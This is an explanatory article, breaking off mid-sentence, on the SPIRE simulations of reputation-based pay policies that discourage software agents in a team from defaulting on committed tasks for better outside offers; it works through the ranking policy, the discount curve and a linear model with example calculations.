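# Lowering the income of agents that break commitments: reputation through pay in multi-agent systems

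## Commitments, defaults and pay: the basic problem

A multi-agent system is a set of programs, sometimes working alongside people, in which each member makes its own decisions. When agents work as a team, they divide up a job and each commits to part of it. An agent that works for pay faces a conflict when someone outside the team offers more for the same hour. One way to discourage it from leaving its team's work is to keep a record of the work it drops and then pay it less, or give it less valuable work, until its record recovers. The fullest study of this idea is SPIRE, a series of computer simulations that a group around Barbara Grosz at Harvard and Sarit Kraus at Bar-Ilan University published between 1999 and 2003.

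### The backup and the better offer

The main example in the SPIRE papers is system administration, where people and software agents together look after a cluster of workstations. Sullivan, Glass and colleagues (1999), in *Intention Reconciliation in the Context of Teamwork*, list the kinds of work involved: answering technical questions, upgrading hardware, restoring deleted files, checking security, running backups, and keeping the printers in paper and toner. Suppose that one of the software agents is due to run a backup on Tuesday at three, and a web user offers to pay it for a search at the same hour. The agent cannot do both. Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, give such a search as an example of work that is outside the agent's duties to the team but earns it a separate payment.

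The backup is the agent's commitment, a task it has undertaken to do for its team. The search is an outside offer, meaning paid work from outside the team that clashes with a committed task. If the agent takes the search, it defaults, which in this literature means that it drops the commitment. Another member who is free at three and able to run the backup can act as the replacement. The replacement earns the value of the backup and no bonus for helping. If everyone is busy, nobody runs the backup.

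Either way, the default causes the team a loss, called the group cost. This covers the effort of finding a replacement and, if there is none, the harm from leaving the task undone. SPIRE splits the group cost equally among all members, including those who kept their commitments. An agent's income is what it earns from team tasks and outside offers, minus its shares of the group costs. Its reputation is its record of defaults, which the team reduces to a number.

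The simulations simplify the setting further. A run lasts 52 weeks, each with 40 time slots. The team has the same set of tasks every week, and each task takes one agent one slot. A central scheduler assigns the tasks at the start of the week. The program then makes outside offers to randomly chosen agents, and these offers are designed to be worth more on average than the team's own tasks.

### Why neither a ban nor a free hand works

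A ban on defaults would be simple, but it would waste money. The settings of the 1999 paper make it possible to work out how much. There are twelve agents. Team tasks are worth between 5 and 100, and outside offers between 100 and 195. A default costs the team about 109 if a replacement steps in, and if nobody does, the cost rises by four times the value of the task. Take a backup worth 50 and a search worth 145, both within those ranges:

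| What happens | Income of the agent itself | Income of all twelve members together |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs the backup | 50 | 50 |
| It takes the search and a replacement runs the backup | 136 | 86 |
| It takes the search and nobody runs the backup | 119 | −164 |

A default leaves the members 36 better off in total if a replacement covers it, and 214 worse off if nobody does. The defaulting agent bears only a twelfth of the cost, so its own income barely differs between the two cases, and it does best to take the search in both. A ban on defaults would prevent the useful ones as well as the harmful ones. However, useful defaults are rare when no replacement is available. At these settings, even the best possible offer could then justify dropping only a task worth 15 or less.

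Sometimes, too, few people would want an agent to keep its commitment. Sullivan, Grosz and Kraus (2000), in *Intention Reconciliation by Collaborative Agents*, mention an agent that abandons a backup to help another system recover from a crash. In their simulations, agents that gave so much weight to future pay that they hardly ever defaulted ended up with "extremely low individual outcomes". Glass and Grosz found something similar among agents that also valued loyalty to the team for its own sake. In a busy team, total income peaked at a moderate level of loyalty, because the most loyal agents turned down offers large enough to make up for the damage from defaulting. The peak was shallow, though, and did not appear when the team had fewer tasks.

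The opposite policy does far more harm. When Sullivan and colleagues ran the 1999 simulation with no penalty beyond the shared group cost, agents defaulted on average over 90 percent of the time. The team had twelve agents for ten tasks in each slot, so only two were idle, and with six to nine outside offers per slot it soon ran out of replacements. The team's income from its own tasks fell to about −2.7, on a scale where 1.0 is what it would have earned with no defaults. Even with outside earnings included, the average agent lost money. Each agent had counted its share of the cost of its own default but not what the other eleven agents' defaults would cost it. The researchers chose harsh settings, with many offers and high group costs, to sharpen the contrast between responsible and careless agents. The size of the loss is therefore a poor guide to losses in real teams, though the mechanism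 does not depend on the exact figures.

An obvious fix is to charge the whole group cost to the agent that caused it. Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002), in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, expect that this would nearly eliminate defaulting, raising the team's income from its tasks but significantly lowering individual incomes. The charge can also deter defaults that would benefit the group. In the backup example, an agent that had to pay the full 109 would clear only 36 from the search, so it would stay with the backup. It would do so even though the members together would gain from its leaving, because the 50 that the replacement earns goes to another agent. A better-balanced division of the cost may exist, but to find it a designer would need to know what outside offers the agents will receive, and may not know this when setting the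 policy.

### How the record bears on the next decision

SPIRE therefore lets the agent choose but changes what each option is worth to it. The scheduler computes a reputation score for each agent from its past defaults, giving older ones less weight. The score affects part of the agent's pay the following week. Under the ranking policy, the agents with the best scores receive the most valuable tasks. Under the discount policy, the scheduler assigns tasks at random, and an agent with a poor score receives only a fraction of the value of some of them. Grosz and colleagues compare this with ordinary employment, where workers who fail to meet their obligations tend to get smaller raises or larger pay cuts.

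The design depends on the members knowing the rule. They know that a default worsens their score and that a worse score lowers their pay, so they consider the lost pay when the next offer arrives. Suppose the agent with the backup expects a default to cost it 100 in later income. After its share of the group cost, the search would bring it only 86 more than the backup, so it stays. If the web user had offered 175, the gain would have been 116 and the agent would have gone. Agents therefore default only for the most valuable offers, and nobody has to list those offers beforehand.

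The score can also reflect how much damage a default does. In the 1999 settings, an agent lost five times as many points for an uncovered default as for a covered one, while in the backup example its share of the group cost only roughly triples. This gives the agent another reason to check whether a colleague is free before it leaves.

The ranking policy differs from a fee for breaking a commitment, which is settled immediately and does not depend on the agent's history. It also differs from social laws, the term in multi-agent planning research for direct constraints on how agents may act, which keep them from getting in one another's way. Sullivan and colleagues found that when the ranking policy was strong enough, agents earned slightly more individually than they would have if no agent had ever defaulted.

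### Three jobs for a pay cut

Lower pay can deter an agent from defaulting, protect the team from relying on it, and show others that it is unreliable. These effects occur at different times and involve different parties, and a scheme can achieve one of them well and another not at all.

Deterrence works before a default, through what the agent expects to earn later. The agent must therefore care about that income and be able to form some estimate of it. SPIRE assumes that its agents belong to a lasting group and want to keep earning in it. An agent that is about to leave has much less to lose, even under a strict rule.

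Protection works after the default and does not depend on the agent's expectations. If the least reliable member no longer holds the most valuable tasks, its next default will do less damage, because the damage from an uncovered default rises with the value of the task. The ranking policy offers this protection, and Grosz and colleagues justify it by the intuition that a team would rather give its most valuable work to the members who have been most responsible. The protection is partial, because in their standard settings only about 30 percent of the tasks are assigned by rank and the rest are assigned at random.

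The discount policy gives no such protection because it assigns every task at random. An agent with a very poor record is as likely as any other to be put in charge of an important backup, and it just earns less for running it. However, the discount policy is a better deterrent when an unreliable agent is the only one able to do a valuable task. The ranking policy has to give that agent the task at full pay, while the discount policy can still withhold part of the money.

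If other agents could see that one of them earned little, they might conclude that it often defaults and decline to work with it, and fear of this could further deter it from defaulting. SPIRE does not include this effect. The scheduler has the complete record of defaults, but an agent knows only its own ranking or score, and the papers describe no way for agents to see one another's pay. Grosz and colleagues left for future work how agents would behave if they knew how responsible their collaborators tend to be. The only record that is supposed to matter to outsiders is the group reputation, a score for the whole team. A team that often fails to deliver wins fewer jobs and has to bid lower for them, which reduces the income of every member, reliable or not.

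Within the team, SPIRE covers deterrence and, under the ranking policy, protection. Any claim that colleagues can infer something about an agent's character from its income needs support from other work.

### Where the research came from

SPIRE grew out of a disagreement between two lines of research on what a rational agent should do with its commitments. The first concerned teamwork. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) formally defined what it means for a group to commit jointly to a common goal, and Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action*, developed SharedPlans, a model of how several agents plan and act together. Theories of this kind differ in detail, but in all of them commitment to the joint activity is what makes it a collaboration. Researchers in the second line argued that agents with limited time and knowledge must be able to revise their plans when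 circumstances change, but they had mostly studied agents with plans of their own that nobody else was counting on.

An agent in a team is subject to both demands. Grosz and colleagues say that much of the earlier work on collaboration and negotiation avoided the difficulty by assuming that commitments are binding. Their examples include work by Levesque and colleagues and Kraus's own work on negotiation. Game theorists had shown that harsh enough punishments could make this assumption hold. In SPIRE, Grosz and colleagues dropped the assumption and studied what happens in a team where some defaulting is acceptable. SPIRE stands for SharedPlans Intention Reconciliation Experiments. Intention reconciliation is the choice between something an agent already intends to do and a new opportunity that rules it out.

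The group used simulation because the problem was too hard to analyze exactly. Each default changes an agent's later tasks and pay, so the game is slightly different every week, and the agents know little about one another. Goldman and Kraus's formal model covered two sellers and three buyers, while the SPIRE teams had 12 members at first and later 60. The 1999 paper studied teams of identical agents under the ranking policy, the 2000 paper studied teams that mixed more and less responsible agents, and the 2002 paper added the discount policy and compared it with the ranking policy.

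The researchers call such rules "social-commitment policies". The label covers any reward or penalty that a community attaches to how its members behave in group work, including a single fee for a single default. "Reputation through income", which is not an established term, describes a narrower family of designs in which an agent's past defaults determine what it can earn next.

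## From a record of defaults to a lower income

Paying an agent less because of its past defaults takes two steps, converting its record into a number and then converting that number into a lower income. The ranking policy and the discount policy count defaults in almost the same way but use the count very differently. In *Learning and Decision-Making for Intention Reconciliation*, Das, Grosz and Pfeffer (2002) simplified both steps in a linear model, which let them work out by algebra when an agent should default.

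### Keeping score

Under the ranking policy, every agent starts with a reputation score of zero. At the end of each week the scheduler multiplies the score by the forgetting factor, γ, and subtracts points for that week's defaults:

new score = γ × old score − 1 × (covered defaults) − 5 × (uncovered defaults)

Grosz and colleagues set γ to 0.5, so half of the old score carries over each week. If an agent drops a backup nobody else can run and then keeps all its commitments, its score is −5 at the end of that week and −2.5, −1.25 and about −0.6 at the end of the next three. A colleague whose first default is dropping a covered task in the fourth week scores −1 and ranks below the first agent.

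The score of an agent that defaults every week falls toward a limit. With one covered default a week, the score goes from −1 to −1.5 to −1.75 and approaches −2, where the agent would regain one point a week through forgetting and lose one for the new default. In general, if an agent gets the same points every week, its score approaches those points divided by 1 − γ, which is twice the weekly points when γ is 0.5.

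### Pay by rank

The scheduler then uses the scores to assign part of the next week's work. The agent with the highest score receives the ten most valuable tasks that it is able and free to do, the next agent receives the ten most valuable that remain, and so on. If several agents have the same score, the scheduler puts them in a random order and deals them tasks one at a time. Once everyone has ten, it assigns the rest at random.

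The settings of the 2002 experiments give a rough idea of how much rank affects an agent's income. A team of 60 has 2,000 tasks a week, or about 33 per agent. Task values run from 5 to 100 in steps of 5, with about 100 tasks at each value, so the 600 tasks assigned by rank are worth 75 or more. Each agent gets ten of these. The ten highest-ranked agents get tasks worth 100, for a total of 1,000 a week each, and the ten lowest-ranked get tasks worth 75, for a total of 750. The other 23 tasks bring each agent about 875 on average, whatever its rank. The lowest-ranked agents can therefore expect to earn about 13 percent less from team tasks than the highest-ranked. The actual gap varies from week to week because task values are random and an agent can do only one task in each slot.

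A designer who wants a stronger policy can assign more tasks by rank. With 20 ranked tasks per agent instead of ten, the same calculation gives about 2,300 a week at the top and 1,200 at the bottom, a gap of nearly half the top income.

Under the ranking policy, the income an agent loses by falling in the ranking goes to the agents that rise. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide what to do with withheld money, but the policy penalizes only agents with worse records than their colleagues. If all 60 members started to default twice as often, with the same mix of covered and uncovered defaults, their scores would eventually double and their order would stay the same. No agent would lose income under the policy, and only the shared group cost would discourage the extra defaults.

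A score that halves every week gets close to zero but never reaches it. When only the order of scores matters, an agent with a single default from months ago would still rank last in a team where nobody else has ever defaulted, and would receive the least valuable of the ranked tasks. This is unlikely to come up in SPIRE, where defaults are common and the researchers discard the first ten weeks of each run so that the scores have time to spread out. It could matter in a real team with very few defaults.

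### Pay by a curve

Under the discount policy the score, x, counts upward from zero, and a higher score is worse. A covered default adds 1 and an uncovered one adds 1.1. Half of the old score carries over each week, as before. The scheduler assigns every task at random, picks ten of each agent's tasks, also at random, and pays for each of those ten:

task value × individual factor × group factor

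The individual factor depends only on the agent's own score:

individual factor = 1.04 / (1 + e^((x − 5)/1.5))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The factor falls along an S-shaped curve, from about 1 at a score of 0 to 0.52 at 5 and 0.04 at 10. Grosz and colleagues fitted the curve to this range because individual scores typically lie within it. The 5 in the formula sets the middle of the fall, and the 1.5 sets how gradual it is. The 1.04 raises the top of the curve, because without it an agent with a spotless record would receive only 97 percent of full pay.

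If an agent has the same number of covered defaults every week, its score settles at twice that number. The table shows how this affects the agent's pay. It leaves out the group factor and the pay the agent gives up on the dropped tasks. At an average task value of 52.5, the ten affected tasks are worth 525 and a full week of 33 tasks is worth about 1,750.

| Covered defaults per week | Settled score | Individual factor | Cut in total task pay | Pay withheld per week |
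|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.92 | 2.5% | 44 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.69 | 9.4% | 164 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.35 | 19.4% | 340 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.12 | 26.3% | 460 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.04 | 28.9% | 506 |

The individual factor makes the penalty look harsher than it is. An agent with four defaults a week loses 88 percent of its pay on the affected tasks but only about a quarter of its total task pay, because the other 23 tasks pay in full. No record can reduce its total task pay by more than 30 percent. The cut also applies only to team tasks, so an agent with plenty of outside offers can make up the loss. Grosz and colleagues therefore made fewer outside offers in these experiments than in their earlier ones. They limited the offers to 30 percent of the number of team tasks, or about ten per agent each week.

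### What the S-shape does

The last column of the table shows the cost of each additional weekly default. The first costs 44 a week, the second another 120, the third 176, the fourth 120 and the fifth 46. An agent that rarely defaults can therefore do so for an exceptional offer and lose little pay, while one that is starting to default regularly faces a sharp fall in pay. Grosz and colleagues chose this pattern so that agents with good reputations could default a moderate number of times without severe punishment.

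The same pattern holds for a single extra default, whose effect fades over the following weeks. One covered default costs an agent with a clean record about 30 in total over all later weeks. It costs an agent that already defaults twice a week about 170, and one that defaults four times a week about 65.

The flat stretch at the bottom of the curve is a weakness because an agent there has little left to lose and little to gain from a small improvement. Cutting back from five defaults a week to four would eventually bring in 46 a week, which may be less than the agent earns from the outside offer it would give up. Stopping altogether pays much better. If an agent with a score of 8 has one clean week, its score drops to 4 and its factor rises from 0.12 to 0.69. After a second clean week, the factor is 0.92. A complete change of behavior therefore pays off within two weeks, but an agent that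 considers only one offer at a time may never try it.

Das and colleagues give a further reason for the S-shape. In the original SPIRE, scores change only at the end of the week, and an agent may have several chances to default before then. They argue that with a straight line, an agent that defaulted once would almost always go on to default all the time. The idea seems to be that the fifth default of the week would lower the agent's income by no more than the first, so an agent that gained from the first would have no reason to stop. They do not report a simulation of this case. Outside offers also differ in value, so a constant loss per default could lead agents to accept only the best ones. This happens in their linear model, although scores there change after every task.

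The discount policy distinguishes much less between covered and uncovered defaults than the ranking policy does. An agent with one uncovered default a week settles at a score of 2.2 and a factor of 0.90, compared with a factor of 0.92 if a replacement had stepped in each time. Grosz and colleagues could not keep the five-to-one ratio because the score directly determines the size of the pay cut. If an uncovered default added five points, one a week would bring the score to 10 and remove nearly all the pay on the affected tasks. Large penalties don't have this effect under the ranking policy, where only the order of the scores matters. With the smaller ratio, an agent's future pay gives it little reason to check whether a colleague is free before it leaves. Its main reason to check is its share of the group cost, which is small in a team of 60.

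### The team's own record

The group factor falls in a straight line as the team's reputation gets worse:

group factor = 1 − X / (41.25 × n)

X is the team's own score, which the simulation updates much as it updates an individual score, and n is the number of members. If each of 60 members has one covered default a week and all these defaults count toward X, the team's score settles at 120 and the factor at 0.95. With four defaults each, the factor is 0.81. Grosz and colleagues chose the numbers so that the factor would usually stay between 0.8 and 1 and matter less than an agent's own record. They note that this part of the cut represents what outsiders are willing to pay, so it is not really part of the team's policy.

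The group factor spreads part of the penalty over the whole team. Under the same assumptions, an agent that goes from no defaults to one a week costs each member, itself included, about 0.4 a week through the group factor. That is negligible for each member but adds up to about 25 across the team. The individual factor costs the defaulting agent 44. The simulation discards the money that either factor takes away.

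### Pay by subtraction

Das and colleagues describe the team as a company that takes jobs from the market and passes them on to its workers. The company keeps part of the payment for each job, and keeps more when the worker has a poor record, because it runs a greater risk that the worker will default. A task with market value M pays the agent:

M + α × GR + β × IR

GR is the group reputation, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. IR is the agent's individual reputation, which ranges from −1 to 0, so it can only lower the agent's pay. The weights α and β set how much each reputation affects pay. In most of the experiments, α is 2, β is 0.5 and the average market value is about 1.

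Both reputations change after every time slot, with no wait for the end of a week:

new IR = γ × old IR − (1 − γ) if the agent defaulted, or γ × old IR if it did not

new GR = γ × old GR + (1 − γ) × (0.5 − share of members that defaulted)

Over time, IR settles around the negative of the share of slots in which the agent defaults. According to Das and colleagues, GR approaches 0.5 if nobody ever defaults, stays around 0 if half the members default, and approaches −0.5 if everyone always defaults. The second formula gives these limits only if it contains the term "0.5 minus the share".

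An agent that never defaults earns 2 from a task with a market value of 1 if its colleagues never default. In a large team where half of the others default, it earns only about 1 from the same task. Its own record can lower its income from the task by at most 0.5. Das and colleagues weighted group reputation this heavily partly to replace the group costs of the original SPIRE, which the linear model leaves out.

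The weights also show how the loss from a default is divided between the agent and its team. In a team of 40, one default lowers the agent's own later pay by about 0.5 in total through its individual reputation. Each member, including the agent, also loses about 0.05 through the group reputation, or 2 for the whole team. The agent therefore bears about 0.55 of a total loss of 2.5. Most of the loss falls on the other members, as with the group cost in SPIRE.

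Subtracting a fixed amount from an agent's pay takes a larger share from low-value tasks, whereas multiplying by a factor takes the same share from every task. If an agent's record reduces its pay by 0.2 per task, it loses a tenth of its pay on a task worth 2 and half on a task worth 0.4. If the group reputation is also poor, the least valuable tasks may end up worth nothing to the agent. Das and colleagues assume that the company then refuses to give the agent such a task because of the risk. An unreliable agent thus loses access to some of the least valuable tasks but keeps the most valuable ones at close to full pay. The ranking policy does the reverse, which protects the team better.

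The linear model applies the penalty to every task, while the other rules affect only about 30 percent of them. Das and colleagues chose this because randomly assigned tasks tend to hide the effect of reputation from an agent that looks only at its own earnings. Under the discount policy's settings, chance alone typically moves the value of an agent's 33 tasks by about 165 from one week to the next, nearly four times the 44 it loses by habitually defaulting once a week. This variation does not matter to an agent that knows the formula, but one that had to learn the cost of a default from its pay would need many weeks to do so.

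The linear model does not include replacements, so it treats covered and uncovered defaults the same. Das and colleagues mention replacements as a possible extension.

### How long a default should count

The forgetting factor, γ, determines how quickly an agent can recover from a default. After four weeks, a default keeps 6 percent of its original weight if γ is 0.5 and 66 percent if γ is 0.9. Grosz and colleagues call 0.5 a moderate rate and used it in all their 2002 experiments, so their results cannot show whether a longer or shorter memory would work better.

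Letting old defaults fade gives an agent a way to earn its pay back. If γ were 1, defaults would never fade, and under the discount policy an agent with one covered default a month would reach a score of 10 in ten months. It would then lose nearly all its pay on the affected tasks, with no prospect of recovery and little reason to behave better. But if defaults fade too fast, the record soon contains little except the last few weeks. Under the ranking policy, this can reverse the order of two agents. Suppose one agent had an uncovered default two weeks ago and another had two covered defaults this week. With γ at 0.5, their scores are −1.25 and −2, so the first agent ranks higher. With γ at 0.9, the first agent's score is about −4, so it ranks lower.

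In the discount policy, a designer who changes γ must also change the rest of the rule. Raising γ lengthens the memory but also makes the scores larger, since the score of an agent that gets the same points every week settles at those points divided by 1 − γ. With γ at 0.9, one covered default a week would lead to a score of 10 instead of 2, and the individual factor would fall from 0.92 to 0.04. The designer would have to stretch the curve to fit the larger scores.

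Das and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each new default by 1 − γ. Whatever the value of γ, an agent that defaults in a fifth of its slots ends up with an IR of about −0.2, and a single default reduces its later pay by a total of β. The forgetting factor determines only how quickly the agent loses this amount. A slow loss deters less if the agent values earlier income more.

Recent economic theory supports forgiving bad performance as much as incentives allow. In *Worker Selection and Efficiency*, Ji and Vong (2025) study a manager who repeatedly chooses one of several equally able workers to do a task. If the task is desirable, the manager keeps the same worker until that worker performs badly, then decides at random whether to choose them again or move on to the next. The chance of choosing them again is as high as it can be without removing the incentive to work hard. Ji and Vong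 show that if any equilibrium can bring about efficient work in their model, this strategy does.

Like the ranking policy, this strategy uses desirable tasks as the reward. It also covers tasks that nobody wants, which SPIRE does not have. The manager may release a worker from such a task only after the worker does it well. All SPIRE tasks have a positive value, so the worst a low-ranked agent can receive is a smaller reward. However, workers in Ji and Vong's model choose how hard to work rather than choosing between a commitment and a better offer, so the model cannot be used to determine what γ should be in a team like SPIRE's.

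### What the agent has to know

How hard it is for an agent to predict how much income it will lose by defaulting varies greatly among the three rules. Under the ranking policy, an agent knows how the scheduler assigns tasks and its own position in the ranking this week and last week. It does not know the other agents' scores or how many of them have defaulted, and its pay next week depends on both. An agent with a score of −2 could be near the top of the list after a bad week for the team and near the bottom after a good one, even if it behaved the same way in both. Grosz and colleagues say that an accurate forecast would require a game-theoretic analysis, which is difficult with many agents, so their agents use a rough estimate instead.

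Under the discount policy, the agent needs little more than its own score and the curve. Because the scheduler assigns all tasks at random, the agent can expect its ten affected tasks to be worth about ten times the average task value. It does not know the formula for the group factor, but it could work out past values from its pay, so the researchers give it those values to average. Glass and Grosz also describe the policies that followed the ranking policy as easier for agents to estimate.

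Under the discount policy, an agent's pay still depends partly on its colleagues, because its individual factor is multiplied by the group factor. A default therefore costs the agent less when its team's reputation is worse, which somewhat weakens the deterrent where it is most needed. For example, going from one default a week to two costs an agent 120 a week when the group factor is 1, but only 96 when it is 0.8.

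In the linear model, an agent's pay depends heavily on how its colleagues behave, but the formula has separate terms for their reputation and its own. A default therefore lowers the agent's IR by the same amount in a good team as in a bad one, and in most cases lowers its pay by the same amount too. The agent can then judge an offer without knowing either reputation, as long as it has a reasonable idea of how much income it would lose by defaulting.

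The discount policy's advantage in dealing with an unreliable agent that nobody can replace is smaller than it first appears. The scheduler picks the affected tasks at random, so the task that only this agent can do still pays in full about 70 percent of the time. If the task is worth 100 and the agent defaults three times a week, it earns about 81 for the task on average. To penalize such an agent reliably, a team would have to apply the cut to every task, as the linear model does, although that model's fixed subtraction takes only a small share of the pay for a valuable task. None of the simulations tested this situation. In Grosz and colleagues' simulations, every agent could do every task, and the linear model does not distinguish between agents' abilities.

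## How an agent weighs a default against its future pay

Each SPIRE agent compares the total income it expects from keeping a commitment with the total it expects from defaulting. In some experiments, it also counts a private sense of responsibility. It then chooses the option with the higher total.

### Income now and income later

Current income is what the agent earns from the decision itself. If it keeps its commitment, this is the pay for the task. If it defaults, this is the value of the outside offer minus its share of the group cost.

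Future expected income covers the weeks that follow. The agent estimates how much it will earn next week from the tasks that its reputation affects, once on the assumption that it defaults and once on the assumption that it does not. Call this estimate F. The agent then assumes that every later week will bring the same amount, but gives each week less weight than the one before. The time discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to income one week later:

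future expected income = δF + δ²F + δ³F + … = F × δ/(1 − δ)

With δ at 0.5, all future income is worth as much to the agent as one week's income. At 0.8 it is worth 4 weeks' income, at 0.85 about 5.7 weeks' and at 0.95 19 weeks'. Small changes in δ therefore have a large effect when δ is close to 1.

Sullivan and colleagues introduced δ in 1999 as a measure of uncertainty, because a forecast for next week becomes less reliable when an agent applies it to later weeks. Grosz and colleagues add that it can work like an interest rate. They ran teams of identical agents with many different values of δ and kept those that gave the highest average income, which were 0.4 under the ranking policy and 0.85 under the discount policy. These values therefore compensate for errors in the forecast as well as reflecting patience.

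Glass and Grosz introduced the infinite sum for agents that do not know when their team will break up, and the 2000 and 2002 papers use it too. In the 1999 simulations the agents did know, and they added up pay only over the weeks that remained. With δ at 0.8, future pay counts as 3.6 weeks' worth when ten weeks are left after the current one, 0.8 when one is left, and nothing in the final week.

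Future expected income leaves out the outside offers the agent will receive later and its share of the group costs from later defaults. Grosz and colleagues acknowledge that including both would make the forecast more accurate, but the agents would first have to learn how often offers arrive and what they are worth.

### Guessing next week's rank

Under the ranking policy, F depends on the agent's future rank. The agent uses the change in its own rank since last week to guess how many colleagues defaulted, and assumes that the same number will default this week. For example, if it rose from seventh place to fifth without defaulting, it concludes that some agents above it defaulted.

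The agent then sorts its colleagues into four groups and expects them to rank in this order:

1. agents now above it that will keep their commitments
2. agents now above it that will default
3. agents now below it that will keep their commitments
4. agents now below it that will default

The agent places itself in group 2 if it keeps its commitment, between groups 2 and 3 if it makes a covered default, and in group 3 if it makes an uncovered one. It knows how the scheduler assigns tasks, so it can run the same procedure on these imagined rankings and add up the value of the ranked tasks it would receive.

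In the team of 60, with its 600 ranked tasks, an agent in twentieth place might expect 10 of the 19 agents above it and 20 of the 40 below it to default. By these rules, its ranked tasks next week would be worth about 955 if it keeps its commitment, 950 after a covered default and 879 after an uncovered one. The forecast loss for one week is therefore about 5 for a covered default and 76 for an uncovered one. With δ at 0.4, the agent multiplies these losses by two thirds, which gives about 3 and 51. The average outside offer is worth 95 more than the average task, so even an uncovered default will often look worthwhile.

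The forecast loss can also be exactly zero, for instance when the agent expects nobody above it to default and a replacement is free, because it then takes the same place in the imagined ranking whether or not it defaults. An agent that forecasts no loss ignores the pay rule, however strict the rule is. Sullivan and colleagues found that the actual loss in these situations averaged 20, so in their 2000 paper they had the program replace a forecast of zero with 20. Agents then defaulted somewhat less often. The correction does not help with forecasts that are too low but above zero, such as the 5 in the example.

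The method also ignores any defaults the agent has already made in the same week, so the fifth appears to cost no more than the first. The researchers accepted this because it let each agent reuse its forecast instead of running the slow scheduling procedure again. The rules can also underestimate how far a defaulting agent will fall. Sullivan and colleagues still considered the forecasts good enough for their purposes, since agents responded reasonably when the policy became stricter or more lenient.

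### Brownie points

To make agents value loyalty for its own sake, Glass and Grosz gave each one a private score, which they called brownie points. Other agents do not see this score, and the scheduler does not use it. Every agent starts with the same positive number of points, and each decision changes the total:

after keeping a commitment: points + (offer value / task value)

after a default: points − (task value)² / offer value

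An agent gains 2.9 points if it keeps a backup worth 50 and turns down a search worth 145, and loses 17.2 if it takes the search. It loses more when it drops a valuable task and less when it leaves for a very good offer. Glass and Grosz squared the task value because tasks are worth less than offers on average, and without the square the deductions would have been too small to matter to an agent with many points.

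Points and money have different units, so the agent rescales both before combining them. It adds current income to future expected income for each option and divides both totals by the larger one. It does the same with the two possible numbers of points. It then takes a weighted average:

utility = (1 − w) × rescaled income + w × rescaled points

The weight w sets how much the agent's points count in its decision. The next table works through the backup and the search under the ranking policy, with δ at 0.4 and w at 0.1, the values Grosz and colleagues used. It assumes the agent has 100 points and expects its ranked tasks next week to be worth 880 if it keeps the backup and 860 if it defaults. It leaves out the group cost.

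| | Keeps the backup | Takes the search |
|---|---|---|
| Current income | 50 | 145 |
| Future expected income | 587 | 573 |
| Total income | 637 | 718 |
| Rescaled income | 0.89 | 1 |
| Brownie points | 102.9 | 82.8 |
| Rescaled points | 1 | 0.80 |
| Utility | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The agent takes the search. It would run the backup only if w were above about 0.37.

The rescaling makes w hard to interpret, because the effect of a given w depends on how large the totals are. If the same agent had 1,000 points, it would lose only 2 percent of them by defaulting, and w would have to be about 0.85 to stop it. A long record of loyalty makes the next default easier, which Glass and Grosz intended. A higher δ reduces the w needed to prevent a default. With δ at 0.8, future income makes up so much of both totals that they differ by less than half a percent, and a w of about 0.02 would be enough. The same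 value of w can therefore describe a very loyal agent in one experiment and a rather disloyal one in another.

Brownie points can also become a weaker deterrent when an agent's record is poor. In simulations that mixed more and less patient agents, Sullivan and colleagues found that the less patient ones entered a cycle of increasing defaults. Defaulting moved them to the bottom of the ranking, where they received less valuable tasks, so outside offers became more attractive. They also lost fewer brownie points by defaulting on these tasks, because the loss depends on the square of the task's value. An agent that leaves for the search loses 17.2 points if it drops a task worth 50, but only 4.3 if the task is worth 25.

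### One decision under the discount policy

Under the discount policy, the agent first adds half of last week's score to the points for this week's defaults so far. The sum is its score at the end of the week if it does not default again. The agent then compares the individual factor at that score with the factor after one more default.

Suppose an agent has a clean record, a group factor of 0.95 and the usual ten affected tasks, worth 525 in total. A covered default would raise its score from 0 to 1 and lower its individual factor from 1.004 to 0.972, so it would earn about 16 less the next week. With δ at 0.85, the agent counts that loss 5.67 times and estimates that the default would cost it about 90.

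This table repeats the calculation for other scores. The figures come from the published formulas, not from a simulation, and leave out group costs. Assuming tasks pay in full, the fourth column gives the share of outside offers that exceed the task's value by more than the agent's estimate. The last column is explained below.

| Change in score | Loss next week | Agent's estimate of the total loss | Offers worth taking | Loss if the agent keeps all later commitments |
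|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 15.8 | 90 | 53% | 22 |
| 1 to 2 | 28.1 | 159 | 7% | 34 |
| 2 to 3 | 46.4 | 263 | 0% | 52 |
| 5 to 6 | 83.4 | 473 | 0% | 95 |
| 8 to 9 | 28.1 | 159 | 7% | 61 |
| 10 to 11 | 8.5 | 48 | 86% | 48 |

An outside offer is worth 95 more than the committed task on average, and at most 190 more. An agent with a clean record therefore accepts about half of its offers. After one default it turns down nearly all further offers that week, and at scores from 2 to 7 no offer is good enough. At a score of 10, however, the curve is nearly flat, so the average offer is again worth about twice what the agent expects to lose. The agent may also give up less by leaving, because a committed task subject to the pay discount pays almost nothing.

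A ruined agent therefore keeps defaulting, but at these settings usually only until the end of the week. When the new week starts, its score has halved to 5, and another default would cost it an estimated 473. It then refuses every offer and its record recovers. To be tempted again at the start of a week, it would need to carry over a score of about 8, which means a score of 16 the week before. An agent receives only about ten offers a week, so it would have to accept most of them every week to stay at that level.

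A patient agent would also rarely get into this position, since it would stop after one or two defaults. A less patient agent is more at risk. With δ at 0.4, even the steepest step on the curve costs it an estimated 56, which is less than most offers bring in, so it could go from a clean record to a ruined one in a single week.

Including the group cost would change little. If the 2002 experiments used the formula from the 1999 paper, an agent in a team of 60 with an average task would pay about 2 for a covered default and about 5 for an uncovered one.

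The agent's forecast assumes that next week's loss will repeat forever, but its score halves every week. The last column of the table corrects for this. If the agent kept all its later commitments, its first default would reduce its later income, weighted by the same δ, by only 22. Its estimate of 90 is four times too high, and at a score of 5 its estimate is five times too high. SPIRE's agents are thus more cautious than their own interests require, which benefits the team. At a score of 10 the two figures happen to agree, because the agent also overlooks a loss that arrives a week later, once its score has fallen back to the steep part of the curve.

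### A single cutoff in the linear model

Das and colleagues showed that in the linear model, the whole forecast reduces to one number, the cutoff. The cutoff is how much more an outside offer must be worth than the committed task before the agent defaults.

They start from the pay formula. If M₀ is the average market value of a task, the agent expects to earn M₀ + α × GR + β × IR in the next time slot. Its individual reputation, IR, will be:

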